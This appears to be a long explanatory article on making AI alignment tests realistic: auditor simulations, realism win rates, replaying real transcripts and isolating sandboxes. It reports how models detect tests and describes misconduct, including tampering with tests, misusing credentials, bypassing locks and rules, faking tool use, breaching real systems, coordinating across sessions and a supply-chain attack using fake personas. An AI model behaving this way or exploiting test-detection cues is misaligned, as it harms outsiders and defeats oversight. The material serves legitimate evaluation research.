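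On the ordinary programming tasks, the best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was only 62% accurate at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, which is a realism win rate of 38%. Most of the others did worse than chance. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often explaining that the situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. The Institute found no confirmed sabotage in these scenarios, and acknowledges that the models' awareness complicates this result.

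The comparison left out GPT-5, so 62% is the best result among Anthropic's models only. The transcripts also differed in a way unrelated to realism, because Sonnet 4.5 did the work in all the real sessions, while each judge had done the simulated work itself. A judge could have recognised its own style or found another model's style odd, and either would have affected its accuracy.

Souly and colleagues argue that some task-driven suspicion may be unavoidable, but that it does no harm if the same tasks are equally common in deployment, because the agent would be just as suspicious there. Results from Kissane and colleagues support the idea that models suspect real users too. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with one another, including some from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, it consistently judged the harmful ones least realistic. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5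 voiced suspicion of a test about 1% of the time when they answered the opening messages of such conversations.

Our test team therefore shouldn't try to remove all suspicion. If the finance manager really is unreachable for two afternoons a month while invoices fall due, an agent that finds this odd in the test will probably find it odd at work. This argument is weaker for the Institute's sabotage scenarios, since few models are currently used in such roles and nobody has a record of how suspicious they would be.

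### Supplying real system prompts and tools

An auditor can borrow parts of a real workplace instead of inventing one. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor an indexed library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, and let it copy or adapt whatever suited the scenario. In five scenarios, the target had to repair a program to pass a test that no correct repair could pass, and the user had told the target not to change the test. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. Over 50 runs, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

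The library also did better than the realism filter in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), in which a second model requests rewrites of unrealistic actions. This is plausible because a rewrite still depends on what the auditor can invent. The judge's reasoning suggests where the gain came from, since it mentioned the test being "too clean" much less often, and unnatural users and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a richer environment to keep track of.

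The library helped much less when the task looked like a test. In another scenario, the target had the means to prevent its own shutdown and learned that a newer model was about to replace it. In the original version, the win rate stayed near zero even when the auditor had the library. In a more detailed and realistic version, the win rate was 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it.

Kissane and colleagues also tried real examples of users' messages in five scenarios that test sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and saw little improvement. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly reports that a prompt generator made individual messages harder to distinguish from real ones, but not longer tests as a whole, because the judge still noticed the harmful scenario and the way the story unfolded. In our office,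 convincing messages from the finance manager would not be enough if every message led neatly towards the moment when the agent has to break a rule.

### Letting the target model criticise the simulation

Critique refinement, the first remedy that Ahlqvist and colleagues propose, uses the target model's judgments of what looks fake. It could apply, for example, when the auditor is about to write a reply from the packaging supplier.

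1. The auditor drafts the reply.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation and the draft, and explains what makes it look like part of a test.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main version of the method, four drafts each go through two rounds of criticism, and the four winners then compete in a knockout. By my count, these steps would take about 30 model calls to produce an action that the ordinary auditor writes in one call.

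The researchers tested the method on 149 of Petri's scenarios and their second remedy, which runs the target inside its real harness, on 24 programming scenarios. Each model judged its own transcripts, and the table gives the realism win rates.

| Target model | 149 scenarios: ordinary Petri | 149 scenarios: critique refinement | 24 programming scenarios: ordinary Petri | 24 programming scenarios: real harness |
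|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped all four models tested, but even afterwards Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recognised the test in more than nine pairs out of ten. On a smaller set of scenarios, 16 rounds of critique raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, while extra drafts alone barely changed it. Each round can remove a fault the critic has just named, whereas a new draft may repeat it.

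The two bounds on awareness can also change by very different amounts. In an earlier, 11-round version of the method, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, while its realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. A team that measured only voiced suspicion would think the problem was solved, although the model could still pick out the test in 89% of pairs.

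Greater realism made the runs less faithful to their intended scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score this faithfulness from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and modestly for the other three models. In the invoice test, for example, the critic might object that an unreachable manager looks contrived, so the auditor would have her answer the phone. The transcript would then look more like a normal day, but the agent would no longer have a reason to approve its own payment.

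To find the cause, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, using ten scenarios especially prone to this drift. Only replacing the critic restored the intended test. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques had taken the scenario's specific aim into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. But the drift doesn't explain away the gain in realism, because win rates also rose in scenarios where the adherence score had hardly fallen.

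A team could spend the same money on longer ordinary tests. The researchers gave Petri's auditor 235 turns instead of 30, let it rewind, and picked the most realistic attempt. With Sonnet 4.6, this method reached 18%, while critique refinement reached 28% on the same comparison. The longer tests found more misbehaviour, so they may be the better choice for a team that only wants to show that a behaviour can occur.

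### Running the target in its real harness

Even with a copied system prompt, the auditor must imitate everything else that a harness adds. Meridian Labs' *Dish* instead runs the target inside a real programming agent, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. The harness supplies its own system prompt, tool definitions and reminders, in the format the model would receive in real use. The auditor still plays the user, and in the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues it also writes the tool results, so the files are invented.

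The win rate rose for all five models, but only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Unprompted mentions of testing stayed roughly the same. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave every model its highest win rate (9% for GPT-5.5) and sharply reduced these mentions.

Part of the gain may come from the judge seeing a real system prompt in the transcript. To check this, the researchers removed the harness's text before the comparison. Most of the improvement remained, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's win rate fell to about its starting level, which suggests that the rest of the test had become no more realistic for that model.

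Many of the programming scenarios were dramatic, such as a chance for the model to copy itself out of the company, so the researchers held the task fixed, as the Institute had. They took 50 real Claude Code sessions, gave the auditor only the first user message from each, and compared each re-creation with the original session. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points. The real harness raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models and lowered it slightly for Opus 4.7. Combining the two methods brought no consistent further gain. With the better of the two, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still had win rates below 20%, so a large gap remained even when the task itself didn't reveal the simulation.

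### Why the two studies reach different answers

The Institute's best judge was wrong in 38% of pairs, and most of the other judges were wrong in more than half. Five months later, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that two newer models were wrong in fewer than 20%, even though the simulations had improved. Souly and Kirk worked on both studies, so a disagreement about what to measure is unlikely to explain the difference.

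Newer models are probably a large part of the explanation. Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared each of the 50 re-creations with all 50 real sessions. With ordinary Petri, the win rate was 46.9% for Haiku 4.5, 31.3% for Sonnet 4.6, 21.8% for Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for Opus 4.8. Each model both did the simulated work and judged it, and the tasks and real sessions were the same for all four. The Institute's 62% is for models from 2025, so a team testing a current model shouldn't assume that it would be fooled as often.

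The judges also had different instructions. The Institute used eight wordings of a prompt asking which transcript was more likely to come from a test, while the later study used only the ranking prompt written by Kissane and colleagues.

The choice of transcripts matters too. The Institute's auditor worked from a summary of the whole session, while the later study's auditor had only the opening message and had to guess the rest. The Institute also seems to have drawn its pairs from the two sets without matching each re-creation to its original. Matching makes the judge's job easier because any difference between the two transcripts is a possible clue. In the later study, Sonnet 4.6's win rate with critique refinement was 33.1% against all 50 real sessions, but below 20% against the matching ones. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

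### When a realistic transcript isn't enough

A judge can only compare what appears in the transcripts. The replica of the shared drive that lacked a permission check would not look fake, because many real drives would let the agent edit the approvals spreadsheet. The win rate could therefore be 50% even though the reported rate of forged approvals was wrong for this company. A clock that stops while the agent thinks may be just as hard to notice in the transcripts. Someone who knows the firm's permissions and working hours could catch both errors, but a model comparing transcripts probably couldn't.

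A judge may also make the opposite mistake and react to details that have no effect on the agent. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that win rates changed, especially for Opus 4.7, when they altered the order in which the transcript file listed the messages, system prompt and tools. That order should make no difference to an agent at work. They also used the target model as critic and judge, so the auditor might learn to score well with that model without becoming more realistic. To check this, they had GPT-5.5 judge Opus 4.8's transcripts and Opus 4.8 judge GPT-5.5's. Both remedies still helped, although the win rates changed.

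There may be no single scale of realism. When Opus 4.7 was the target, the judge rated tests in the real harness more realistic than real sessions 13.6% of the time, compared with 15.8% for ordinary Petri tests. But when the two kinds of test were compared directly, the judge rated the real-harness test more realistic in 59.2% of pairs. One transcript may have a more convincing system prompt and another more convincing files, and which of these matters depends on what the transcript is compared with.

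An average win rate can also hide the transcripts that look least realistic. If our office has a realism win rate of 30%, every transcript might score close to 30%, or half might score 60% and the other half zero. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that it is in a test. If so, the simulation might distort hardly any runs in the first case and half of them in the second. The team should therefore report each transcript's win rate as well as the average.

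A higher win rate also does not predict how behaviour will change. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, realism rose sevenfold with no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw misbehaviour rise in some models and fall in GPT-5.5.

The comparison also depends on having suitable real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used sets of 25 and 30, partly from one researcher's own programming sessions, and they warn that the metric depends heavily on this choice. Programming sessions would be the wrong reference for a simulated accounts office, for example. A company that has not yet deployed an agent has no transcripts of its own. Records of its human clerks' work could help the team build the simulated office, but they would be a poor reference for the judge, which could identify them immediately because they contain no tool calls.

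## Building tests from records of real work

A test team can also build a test from a real transcript by cutting it at a chosen point and letting the target model continue from there, so that most of what the model reads comes from actual work. Suppose the company has been using an older agent in its accounts office. In one session, a clerk asked about a supplier's statement, the agent opened some files and answered, and the clerk then wrote "fine, pay the packaging one too". The team keeps everything up to and including that message, deletes what the older agent did next, and gives the shortened session to the target model. Researchers call the retained part the prefix.

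Records of real work already contain the workers, the files and the disorder of an ordinary workday, so the team doesn't have to invent them. It still has to decide which sessions to use and where to cut them, and it needs a source of tool results once the new model does something that the older agent in the records didn't.

### From a recorded session to a test

To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in the office, a team should draw sessions at random. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations and cuts each conversation immediately after the sampled message. A team looking for one particular behaviour can instead pick sessions where it seems likely and cut them where it might arise, but the measured frequency then applies only to those moments, not to the office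 as a whole.

The team also has to remove personal data without changing the task. If a program replaces the supplier's name in the email but not in the contract, the agent sees a mismatch that looks like fraud. If it replaces £7,200 with a blank, the agent can't apply the £5,000 rule. So the replacements have to be consistent across files and keep each amount on the same side of the limit. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI says it believes its removal of personal data may have caused graders to wrongly accuse the model of fabricating facts.

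Lim and Neo cut records only at the end of a turn, which includes the user's message and everything the agent does before handing control back. A cut in the middle of a turn would leave the new model with a half-finished plan. Even when the cut falls between turns, the new model inherits what the older agent did. If the older agent promised the clerk that the money would go out by noon, the new model starts with that promise already made.

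The easiest source of tool results is the record itself. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock" replay, in which a new model receives the same results the old one received, and software compares the conclusions they reach at each step. A company could rerun fifty past investigations this way whenever it upgrades its model, without touching a live system. But if the new agent opens a file of bank details that the old agent never opened, the record contains no result to return. Running the call on the live system would return current data, which might show an invoice as paid when it was still unpaid during the original investigation. Any payment the agent made there would also move real money. The company therefore needs a coded replica of the system, or a language model that writes results using the record as a guide.

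Graders have to ignore the older agent's mistakes. OpenAI's graders label only the final turn. Lim and Neo mark where the earlier part of the transcript ends and tell the judge to read that part only for context.

### OpenAI's forecasts for chat models

OpenAI tested its method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. For each forecast, the new model wrote one reply to each sampled prefix from its predecessor's conversations. OpenAI used GPT-5 graders to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about what a tool had returned. After release, it ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model to compare the forecast rates with the real ones.

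The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published GPT-5.4 forecast uses these blind April predictions. The March predictions did not beat either of OpenAI's two baselines by a statistically significant margin.

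One baseline was a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its system cards. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The 13 cases are pooled over three model changes, and only four come from the blind forecast.

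Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremist content. The prompts never drew an unsafe answer in that category, so they predicted no change. Excluding that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. The simulation probably predicts the direction of change better, but the headline percentages make its advantage look more certain than it is.

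### Comparison with the previous model's rates

The other baseline was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. OpenAI had predicted that the simulation would do better than this baseline, but the data did not support the prediction. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
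|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation detected the tripling of false claims about tools, which an estimate based on the old rate would have missed. But its estimate was off by a factor of 21 for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The old rate was off by a factor of about three.

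To compare the two methods, OpenAI scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a rate p and graders flag K of N replies, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p-value 0.66 on the registered test). Common behaviours strongly affect this average, and three of the rows above (tool results, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) account for nearly all of the total difference.

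OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically appear as about 7 or 15. It also reports that the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater. This accuracy is useful, but the rates published for GPT-5.4 imply that simply copying GPT-5.2's rates would have given almost the same median error, about 1.5 times, and a smaller worst error, about five times.

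OpenAI replies that the simulation does better where it matters, on behaviours whose rates changed. It came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. A launch decision does depend mostly on what has changed, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change. Picking them afterwards guarantees that the old rates will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

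A team with real rates for an older agent and simulations of both the older and new agents can combine them. Suppose the older agent approved its own payments in 1% of real sessions, while a simulation puts the older agent at 2% and the new one at 4%. If the simulation overstates both rates by the same factor, the new agent's real rate should be about 2%. For the nine kinds of disallowed content in OpenAI's tables, this adjustment would have reduced the median error for GPT-5.4 to about 1.25, compared with about 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.4 for the old rates. Nine categories are too few to show that the adjustment reliably helps, but it requires no further simulation once the team has simulated both models. In its later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares one simulation with another to cancel some of the errors they share.

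### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users bring different requests to the new model. To separate these causes, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results with what the model had actually done. The requests were the same in both cases, so any systematic gap came from the simulation. Most of the largest forecast errors came from this gap. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product.

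Our test team can run the same check before it tests the new agent, by replaying the older agent on that agent's recorded sessions. If the older agent approved its own payment in 2% of comparable recorded sessions but does so in 6% of the replayed ones, the team knows that something in its replay is wrong.

The check doesn't validate the graders, because the same graders score both the simulated and the real work. If they flag every payment made without a chat message, including those the manager approved by phone, the simulated and real rates can match exactly and both be too high.

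A company that keeps improving its simulation can also lose the ability to check its forecasts. OpenAI changed its pipeline so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. To do that, it would have needed to keep the old pipeline or rerun the forecast with the new one.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the almost 100% for conventional tests. OpenAI's automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would also have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the search in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

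### Agents whose tools change things

A chat model may reply with a few paragraphs of text, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls in a single turn, each of which depends on the effects of the last. OpenAI tried its method on roughly 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, its programming agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session. Another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote simulated tool results, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the damage the test was meant to predict.

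This simulator had four aids. It could read the original session, so a repeated call could get the same result, including any network failure. It had a copy of the code as it stood on the day of the session, in a sealed environment where it could run commands. It could search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services. For the invoice agent, the equivalents would be the March session, a backup of the drive and ledger from that morning, a log of past replies from the accounting software, and read-only access to the supplier's portal.

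A judge running on GPT-5.4 then saw the shared prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time before the simulator had these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had rewritten the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result may partly reflect tuning against that judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol later judged simulated versions of its own sessions, it picked the simulated one as real 42% of the time.

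OpenAI checked this part of the work mostly for realism. It also simulated GPT-5.4, whose behaviour was already known, on the model's own sessions. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The paper gives a forecast for GPT-5.5 but does not compare it with the model's actual behaviour.

The system card for GPT-5.6 comes closer to comparing simulated behaviour with real use. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says it saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real use inside the company, but gives no figures. Some of the recorded sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so employees were already using the model when OpenAI collected them. More recently, OpenAI ran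 the method on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, also in simulation.

All of this evidence comes from programming, where the work sits in a folder of files that a team can restore exactly. An accounts office would be harder to restore because banks and suppliers hold part of its state.

### Continuing a real session towards a chosen situation

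Random replay rarely produces the situation a team most wants to see. A year of accounts sessions may not include a morning when the manager was silent, the invoice was overdue and the permission was loose, all at the same time. *Continuation Audits*, Lim and Neo's method, starts with a real session and lets an auditor steer what follows.

A language model reads the session and a short description of the desired situation, ranks the possible places to cut the session, and picks the best one. The auditor then continues the session from that point for up to three exchanges, matching the user's tone and staying consistent with the state of the project.

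Lim and Neo took their material from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 programming sessions. They kept English sessions in which Claude Code was the agent and had written all the code, and dropped any with known misbehaviour. They picked 100 of the remaining 716, with at most four from any one project. Three models each continued all 100 sessions in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits.

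In one scenario, the agent's login fails and a nearby file contains a colleague's working credentials. In another, the file the agent has to edit is read-only. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change. The table shows the share of sessions in which the model used the credentials, bypassed the read-only restriction, or edited files without being asked.

| Scenario | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Model with the highest rate |
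|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | 1% | 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Questions only | 6% | 31% | Kimi K3 |
| Read-only file | 87% | 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

How often the agents overstepped depended far more on the scenario than on the model, and each scenario had a different worst model, so a single overall rate would mean very little. In the credentials scenario, a difference of six cases to one is too small to rank the models with any confidence. Kimi K3's lead on questions is clearer, since the next model scored 15%.

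These rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real programming, because Lim and Neo chose both the situation and the cut. They also don't measure exactly how often agents give in to temptation, because in some of the credentials runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. If only 20 of 100 agents had seen the login and four had used it, the reported 4% would correspond to a rate of 20% among those who saw it. The auditor was told to observe more than provoke, which kept the sessions natural but made such runs more likely.

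The read-only result was ambiguous because an agent may take a locked file for a broken permission and repair it in good faith. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a project rule forbidding changes to read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped changing them completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the restriction and reasoned that it had to "work around it". Most of the original 87–94% therefore seems to reflect how the models interpreted an unexplained lock. The invoice agent could make the opposite mistake and take a carelessly granted permission as authorization to approve payments.

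### How realistic the continuations were

The realism win rates in the previous section, 0.42 for continuations and 0.43 for their source sessions, come from only 90 of the 900 audits and 10 of the 100 sessions. On average, a continuation's win rate was 0.012 below that of its own source, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.040 below to 0.015 above.

Since audits built from scratch scored only 0.29, this is good evidence that a real opening helps. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the part the auditor wrote, because the judge was comparing a real session with one that still contained a real opening. The choice of starting session accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. The auditor and the judge also ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the judge may have missed oddities that the auditor tended to produce.

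A mostly genuine transcript suits the team's aim of fooling the target model, because the target reads the prefix too. In the 900 audits, no model stated that it was in a test and five wondered whether it was, compared with one in the 100 unaltered sessions. One of the suspicious remarks was about an identifier the auditor had made up, which Kimi K3 called a "fake mocked value", so one careless invention near the end can raise suspicion even after a long genuine opening.

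The scan also did not check whether a target model suspected that it hadn't written "its own" earlier messages. Claude wrote every prefix, and none of the three target models was Claude. A model may notice this and behave differently.

### Adding a single request

LURE ("live-usage replay evaluations") is a simpler method by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa (2026). Lim and Neo describe it as replaying a real session with an agent and adding one request at the end that bears on alignment. In the accounts office, the team might replay a real morning's work and add a last message from the clerk: "Manager's out, just approve the packaging invoice yourself."

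Almost nothing in a test built from real records is invented, so little except the request itself is likely to look suspicious to the model. The request still has to fit the session. If a clerk has typed in fragments all morning, the request shouldn't be a careful paragraph about approval rules.

Lim and Neo argue that some behaviour appears only over several exchanges, so a single added message can't produce it. In one of their audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's account to submit code. The user objected and asked whether it could close the submission, and the model used the colleague's account again to do so. A test with a single request would have ended before the objection and missed this second use.

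Appending a direct request also tests whether the agent questions an instruction to approve the invoice, rather than whether it would approve the invoice unasked. To study unprompted approval, the team would have to end on an ordinary message such as "has the packaging one gone out yet?" and make sure that the tools give the agent the option of approving the invoice.

### What the records leave out

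The companies that run the models have the best records, and outsiders have to rely on public ones. OpenAI tested how much accuracy is lost with public records by repeating its forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is not much better than chance.

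Even OpenAI's own sample for the ChatGPT forecasts left out business accounts and every conversation with an attached file, which cover much of what an office would care about. The 92% and 1.5 times figures are therefore weak evidence about an agent that mostly opens invoices.

Records also depend on the model that helped create them. If the older agent was bad at reconciling accounts, the clerks will have stopped asking it to, and no replay will show how the new agent handles the task. If the older agent always asked before paying, every recorded prefix shows an agent that asks, and the new one may do the same. OpenAI found that this kind of mismatch caused fairly small errors between neighbouring GPT-5 models, but warns against assuming the same when a model gains new abilities or tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal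 use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures, which shows how a company can extend its records, though only after something has gone wrong.

A random sample of sessions can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in n sessions, the chance that it is absent from a random sample of m sessions is (1 − 1/n)^m. For an agent that misdirects a payment once in 1,000 sessions, a sample of 2,000 has about a 14% chance of containing no misdirected payments. OpenAI puts the limit of its own method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A team can oversample risky sessions and weight the results to correct for it, but this only helps if the team can tell which sessions are risky and has some of them.

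The method is least developed for groups of agents working together. WildChat and SWE-Chat record people working with an assistant or a programming agent, and public records of groups of agents seem scarce. Such records would also be harder to replay. Suppose the team replays the morning when the purchasing agent asked Dana to hold the £7,200 payment, and replaces only the payments agent. If the new payments agent asks the purchasing agent a question that the old one never asked, the recorded messages contain no answer, and everything the purchasing agent wrote afterwards may no longer make sense. The team then has to rerun the other agents too, and after a few exchanges the record is little more than a realistic starting point.

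## Isolating the environment, and what agents believe about it

A team building a test office has to decide whether the agent can reach the bank, the packaging supplier and the rest of the internet. Live connections are realistic because the agent uses the same supplier portal as it would at work, but a mistaken payment would move real money and a misleading email would reach a real person. Cutting the connections protects outsiders, but the agent may notice that every web search fails, or that a large bank seems to have only one customer.

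An isolated environment can also reveal who built it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. If an agent in a simulated accounts office finds a testing organisation's name on the computers, it has good reason to doubt that the office is real.

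### Four ways to handle the outside world

A fully isolated environment has no connection to outside systems, and programs or language models inside it supply everything the agent sees. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's model this way in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Other language models wrote all the tool results, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The auditor model made mistakes with details such as hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file), so the researchers gave it simple tools for producing them. They also told it to rewrite any result in which Astra spotted an inaccuracy.

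A team can also put local copies of public services inside the environment, such as a software library that lets agents install ordinary programs without using the internet. But if several runs share one copy, agents in different runs can communicate through it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* and *AI Safety* both describe this happening in OpenAI's tests, where agents noticed others through an internal package repository and left notes there for other sessions. Each run therefore needs its own copy, or one that agents can read but not change.

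Inert tools take less work to build. The invoice agent calls a tool to send a payment, the tool records the call and returns "payment scheduled", and nothing else happens. This is enough to show that the agent tried to pay, and it works well if the payment is the last thing the agent does. But if the agent later checks the ledger, the payment will be missing, and anything the agent does after that is hard to interpret.

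An inert reply from a person can be worse than one from a tool. Whenever Astra asked its user a question, it received the same automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Souly and colleagues found that, in the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the automatic message as permission in 44%, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. If our agent asks "may I approve this payment myself?" and receives a canned reply to carry on, the test team has arguably given it permission.

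The remaining option is live access with a monitor that can block actions. The agent could read the real supplier's portal, while a person or program holds every outgoing email and payment for review. Many firms already review payments this way, so it need not look strange to the agent. The monitor should give more weight to the agent's actions than to its stated reasons. Anthropic's alignment assessment of several 2026 incidents found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

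### Environments that turned out to be open

A team can be wrong about whether its environment is isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity.

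Finding such incidents afterwards is difficult too. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite disclosures from Meta, about an outside company's cyber evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and from Google, about one of its models gaining unauthorised access to three outside systems. A "no internet" statement in a design document is therefore weak evidence that an environment is isolated. The team should try to reach outside systems from within the environment before every batch of runs.

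### The Institute's July 2026 incident

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, to let them download tools and to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The Institute also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was targeting as "personas".

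The maintainer refused the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student had warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit the student from another false account. The Institute found no evidence of lasting harm, but people outside the test had to defend themselves against the agent without knowing that it was being tested.

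The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. The Institute contained it within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but AISI says monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught it sooner. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. This can't fully explain why agents overstepped, since they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

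### How a wrong belief distorts a result

At first, the Institute could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Researchers have to infer a model's belief from its reasoning, answers and actions, and these can conflict. Anthropic first attributed its own incidents to its models' mistaken belief that the targets were simulated, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements alone.

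A small table can list the possible errors, subject to that caution. Suppose the test team wants to predict how often the invoice agent will break rules at work, where the agent will normally treat the office as real.

| | Agent treats the office as real | Agent treats the office as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Office is simulated | The belief adds no error, though other flaws in the simulation may. | The predicted rate is too high if the agent takes liberties because it thinks nobody can come to harm. |
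| Office is real | This is normal deployment, so the belief adds no error to the prediction. | The agent may do real harm that it considers harmless. A prediction from runs where it took the office as real is too low. |

Evaluation awareness usually makes the predicted rate too low, which is the opposite of the error in the top right cell. An agent can suspect both things at once, which makes the direction of the error unclear.

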